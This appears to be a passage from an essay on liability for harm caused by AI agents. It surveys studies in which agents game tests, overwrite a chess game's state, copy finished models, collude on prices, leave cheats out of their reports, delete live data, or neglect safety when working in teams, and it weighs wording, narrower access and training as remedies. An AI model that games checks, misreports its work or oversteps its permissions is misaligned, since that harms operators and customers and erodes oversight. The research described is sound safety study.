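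California has had trouble getting these records. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. A judge could order OpenAI to produce more records.

It would also matter who at OpenAI received the early warnings, but perhaps less than the company hopes. American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job, if the information is relevant to their duties. If OpenAI's leaders were unaware of the message board, as the company says, that may protect them from personal blame without protecting OpenAI from liability.

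Four companies hold the missing evidence in the PocketOS case. Anthropic could say how often in testing Claude Opus 4.6 deleted things based on a guess, and Cursor could say how many customers had complained of similar deletions. Railway could show what its website displayed when PocketOS created the token, and PocketOS could produce any messages in which its staff discussed what the token allowed.

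Documents from before the harm also help correct for hindsight bias. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in a legal setting in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Other participants learned that the flood had happened, and a majority judged the city negligent for not taking the same precaution.

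Jurors in an AI case will already know what the agent did. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises them to document their risk controls. A dated risk assessment could help a company show that it had looked for the danger and had good reasons for thinking it remote, but it could also badly damage the defence of a company that had identified the danger and gone ahead anyway.

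## Would a clearer goal or narrower access have prevented the harm?

Suppose the mail-order company could repeat the run that deleted its live orders, changing one thing each time. If a more careful instruction prevents the deletion, the case against the programmer is stronger. If a password with narrower access prevents it, the case against whoever issued the original password is stronger. If the agent deletes live orders even when its instructions plainly forbid it, the case against the AI company is stronger.

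This test has limits. Better training might have saved the same orders as a better sentence, so finding that the programmer could have prevented the harm doesn't clear the AI company. The programmer is at fault for leaving out a sentence only if a careful person would have thought of it. Companies rarely repeat an accident to see what would have prevented it, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who change the wording or the access and run the same task many times.

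### Instructions for tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the automatic tests in two collections of programming problems to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require a prime-checking program to report that 7 is not prime. An agent that passes must have broken the specification, so nobody has to judge whether it cheated.

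They tried four wordings of the instructions on short, self-contained problems. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests without modifying them. Another dropped the demand to pass. A stricter one said that a correct program mattered more than passing flawed tests, and the strictest told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92 percent of the problems under loose wording and 1 percent under the strictest. The older o3's rate fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. Both models still cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the instructions merely dropped the demand to pass.

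Strict wording had much less effect on larger problems from real software projects, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent. These rates come from models that are now old, but the gap between the two collections still matters because companies mostly want agents for the larger kind of work.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, repeated the design on newer models with 20 small programming tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Ozer and Nti told the agent to follow the specification, said the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and forbade changes to the test file. They didn't say which took priority if the specification and a test conflicted. In later runs, they added that the specification takes priority, that the agent should leave a contradictory test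 failing, and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome.

| Model | Cheated under the original instructions (120 runs) | Cheated with the addition (40 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The two columns are not perfectly matched, because some of the original runs included a threat to shut the model down or a note that a human auditor would review its changes, and the later runs included neither. This difference can't explain the whole drop, because Gemini cheated in every original condition.

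On these small tasks, a clearer goal removed the cheating, which counts against an operator who leaves such a conflict unresolved. But the two Claude models reported the contradictory test in 238 of 240 runs without a clearer goal, so a developer can evidently train a model to handle this conflict properly.

In 97 percent of the cheating runs, the agent's reasoning noted that the test and the specification disagreed, but only 30 percent of the final reports explained this clearly. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, and Gemini in none of its 120. An operator who read Kimi's explanation could have repaired the program, but Gemini's reports gave its operator no reason to check.

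### When an honest route is open

Most real tasks can be done without cheating, so it matters whether agents also cheat on those. In an early experiment, reported in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told models to win against a powerful chess engine and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some models overwrote the file that stored the pieces' positions. *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI's o1-preview attempted to cheat in 37 percent of games and DeepSeek R1 in 11 percent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The wording therefore mattered much less for the two models trained to reason at length than for the older kind.

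The instruction to win didn't mention the rules of chess, so one could blame the researchers for setting a vague goal. It is harder to blame a vague goal in METR's 2025 tests of o3. In one task, the model had to make a training program run faster without changing the finished model it produces. It could cheat by copying a finished model that was already on the computer. o3 cheated almost every time. METR also tried several changes to the instructions.

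*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication from a one-week course project, found that o3 cheated in all ten runs. It cheated just as often when told that it couldn't just copy the finished model, and when given a long, carefully organised rewrite of the request. Adding that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number to three in ten. When the experimenter rewrote the request as a casual message from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating. Ten runs per wording is very few, and another AI model judged which runs were cheats. But o3 probably hadn't misunderstood the task, since the threat of disqualification reduced cheating after a plain prohibition had not.

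Newer models have not clearly improved on this. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a hidden flaw in the data. In one task, the training data contained near-copies of the test cases, so the agent could look up answers instead of working out a rule. Looking up answers raised its visible score but failed on fresh data. An honest method was available in two of the three kinds of task. In the third, there was no pattern to find, and the honest result was to report that.

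Half the runs included a rule against such shortcuts, but the rule reduced cheating only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, with its rate falling from 62 to 38 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51 to 59 percent. Asking agents to write down whether each attempt was valid didn't help.

Ozer and Nti also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and their added instruction ended its cheating completely. The choice of models therefore doesn't fully explain why the two results differ. A likely explanation is that Ozer and Nti told the agent what to do instead of cheating and accepted an honest report as success. Prasad and colleagues prohibited shortcuts but still told the agent to keep raising its score until time ran out. Nobody has tested that explanation by swapping the two kinds of instruction.

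*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares eight settings, most of them outside programming. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it by recording an invalid sale. An explicit ban reduced this almost to zero. Bans had a smaller effect on programming tasks with a faulty test. Each ban named the loophole the researchers were measuring, and they acknowledge that a real operator would seldom know all the loopholes. Their results are therefore close to the best a prohibition could achieve with those models.

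### What training adds

Models given identical instructions can cheat at different rates, so wording alone does not decide whether agents cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning that taught it to reason. In all four pairs, the later model gamed its instructions more often, by between 32 and 170 percent. The increase averaged 43 percent outside programming and 301 percent within it. Some of the earlier models were too weak to carry out the more complicated cheats, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability.

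Developers can't rely on prohibitions either. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four models on programming tasks with known loopholes and varied what the instructions said about using them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating, but all four models still learned to cheat. In some of their reasoning, the models described the cheat as a way to prevent cheating.

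In an experiment reported in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained versions of a small open-weight OpenAI model to follow stated rules or values, then trained them on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The character training did not prevent cheating on new impossible tasks. These results strengthen the case against a developer that rewards cheating in training and leaves its customers to forbid it.

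### Small changes to a profit instruction

An operator may also cause harm with wording that looks harmless. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. Each agent was instructed to maximise its seller's long-run profit. They could see each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate.

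Fish and colleagues compared two endings for that instruction, with 21 runs of each. The profitability ending told agents to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The undercutting ending reminded them that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Ordinary competition in this market would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. Agents with the undercutting ending charged 1.69 on average. Those with the profitability ending charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price. Neither ending mentioned cooperating with the competitor, but customers would have paid more than the competitive price in both cases.

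Fish and colleagues asked agents with either ending whether a lower price would sell more, and the agents answered yes every time, so the undercutting ending didn't work by giving them new information. The profitability ending made agents write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers restarted runs from an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more.

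The researchers also told agents to prefer earlier profits. According to economic theory, sellers who care less about future profits should find it harder to keep prices high, but the average price was 1.685, almost exactly the same as without the instruction. A seller who chose the wording carefully could have added this instruction and still not protected buyers.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability ending with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and the average price was 1.79. They didn't report a run with the undercutting ending, so their update shows that overpricing persists but doesn't test whether the wording still matters as much. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared both endings on DeepSeek-V3.1. The average price was 1.73 with the profitability ending and 1.40, slightly below the competitive level, with the undercutting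 ending.

Garra then tried to lower the price that the profitability ending produced. A warning that somebody was monitoring the market lowered it to 1.58. Subtracting a penalty for overcharging from the profit that each agent saw lowered it to 1.51, although the agents didn't know how the penalty worked. The penalty's effect supports Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of incomplete goals, because the penalty included customers' losses in the score. With only seven runs per condition, the exact figures are uncertain.

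A seller who chose the profitability ending in good faith in 2023 could hardly have foreseen any of this, but one who uses it now could test both endings in a simulated market before letting the agent set real prices.

### Letting an agent ask or stop

An operator can let the agent ask about missing details instead of trying to write a complete instruction. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025). They removed details from descriptions of real software faults and let agents question a simulated user who had the full description. Agents that asked questions recovered much of the missing information and fixed more faults. But the agents were poor at telling whether a description was complete, so they often failed to ask unless the researchers required them to.

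A simulated user answers at once, so that study doesn't show how much time people would spend answering questions. As a rough calculation, suppose answering a question takes a programmer five minutes, worth $5, and a bad deletion costs $50,000. The question is worth asking if it lowers the chance of the deletion by at least one in 10,000. If the average risk is one in a million, asking a question in every run would cost 100 times as much as it saved. An agent therefore has to recognise the few runs in which it is unsure about something important. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* describes the same trade-off between serious mistakes and lost convenience, and recommends check-ins for high-stakes decisions.

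Letting the agent stop takes less of people's time, because a person has to respond only when it gives up. Zhong and colleagues let agents end an impossible task by flagging it for a human. On the larger software problems, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, a much bigger improvement than stricter wording achieved. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. Performance on ordinary tasks fell relatively little.

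Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on the developer. Giving models a way out of impossible tasks greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI and xAI models, but it had no effect on other companies' models or made them cheat slightly more. It worked best in a data-entry task where one file was empty. When the agent could skip that file, almost every model stopped inventing an answer.

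An option to stop might also have reduced the motive for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's test gave agents no credit for reporting that a task was impossible.

### Restricting access while keeping the task the same

Few researchers have changed an agent's permissions and nothing else. Zhong and colleagues did so by giving agents full access to the tests, permission only to read them, or no access. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary problems, because programmers use tests to find their mistakes. Read-only access preserved performance on ordinary problems and stopped agents from rewriting the tests.

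The benefit of read-only access depended on how each model cheated. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly rewrote the tests, so losing that permission made a large difference for a model like Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 had other methods, such as writing a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. An agent needs permission to write code to do the job, so no access setting could have removed that method. Similarly, 440 of the 467 cheats that Ozer and Nti recorded did not change the test file.

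Narrower access therefore works best when the harm requires a permission that the job doesn't. A token that could only manage web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the model guessed. The chess models could have played without permission to edit the stored position. Narrower access would help less with an agent that pays invoices, because the agent needs the permission it might misuse.

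Restrictions also make agents less useful. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a defense against prompt injection that tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that untrusted data should not influence. An agent with this defense completed 77 percent of a set of office tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected one. Many companies would accept that drop for an agent with access to payroll, though perhaps not for one that drafts meeting notes.

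### Approvals that people don't read

An operator can keep an agent's access broad and require a person to approve each risky action. This helps only if the person reads the request. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17 percent of the people studied paid attention to permissions when installing a phone app.

Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93 percent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. How users' behavior changes with experience is better evidence. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often,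 so some of them had replaced approving each action with supervising the agent as it worked.

Narrower access can make approvals more useful by making them rarer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining the agent to chosen folders and network addresses reduced permission requests by 84 percent in its own work. With that reduction, someone who had been spending ten seconds on each of 100 daily requests would spend less than three minutes a day on them instead of about 17. The remaining requests would be more likely to deserve attention.

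Telling an agent that its work will be reviewed may change its behavior even if nobody does the review. When Ozer and Nti told agents that a human auditor would check every file change, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fell from 97 to 75 percent, and Kimi K3's fell from 57 of 60 runs to 26 of 60. The other cheating models hardly responded, and in Ozer and Nti's preregistered analysis, the overall effect was too uncertain to count as a finding.

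### Teams of agents

Clear goals can also get lost when several agents share the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make it catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

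Both goals were explicit, yet teams gave patient safety much less weight than a single agent running on the same model. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for a single agent, and about 35 points lower for teams of Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7. For two less capable models, the gap was only one and five points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on a different task.

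Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the gap shrank by 84 percent. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead and have the manager provide a written safety specification. A group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat on the sepsis task, but not consistently elsewhere. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming a safety lead worked better than these three measures. The specification alone helped only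 modestly and inconsistently.

The safety lead had authority to change any agent's files. All the programmers already had tools for editing the shared files, so the researchers had changed one agent's authority, not its capabilities. Boundaries within a team can therefore be too narrow if every agent stays within its own part and none is authorised to fix a danger in the combined work. Least privilege still makes sense for passwords and live data, but somebody has to be responsible for the result.

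Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as correct. A hospital might reasonably prefer a different balance between missed cases and cost.

### From tests to real use

The experiments indicate that instructions work best when they specify what to do in a conflict and accept an honest failure, and less well when they only forbid cheating. But most of the harm in these tests is a misleading score, and none of the tests measures how often a clearer instruction would stop an agent from deleting a stranger's data.

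Researchers also wrote their best instructions after they knew how agents would cheat, but an operator has to write instructions before knowing this. An experiment that prevents the harm by adding exactly the right sentence shows that the original goal contributed to the harm, but it provides little evidence about whether the operator was careless.

Short tests may also understate the problem. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that agents playing a series of text games often played several before they first cheated. After cheating once, they were much more likely to do it again. Two of the five models never cheated in that set-up, but a one-game test could have missed the behaviour in the other three.

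Evidence from real use consists mostly of failures. The PocketOS and Replit deletions prove that written rules can fail, but nobody reports the deletions that a rule prevented. In a more realistic test, OpenAI reported a more than hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure, but the test didn't isolate the effect of wording. In the Köbis experiments, as in most of those above, prohibitions reduced dishonesty but usually didn't end it.

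The missing experiment would vary wording and access separately on the same realistic task. Researchers could copy a small company's systems and ask agents to do an ordinary job there, such as clearing out test records. Some agents would get a hurried instruction and others a careful one, and half of each group would get broad access and the other half narrow access. People who had never seen the agents fail would have to write the careful instruction. The researchers would record how much of the job each agent finished and what it damaged.

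Such an experiment would need many runs, because serious damage is rare. If careful wording cut the rate of harmful deletions from one in 1,000 runs to one in 2,000, researchers would need about 47,000 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 190,000 for all four combinations. Ozer and Nti's first 600 runs cost $14.23, and at that price the whole experiment would cost about $4,500. Realistic tasks take far longer and would cost much more, but a large developer could afford them and already has the models and computers.
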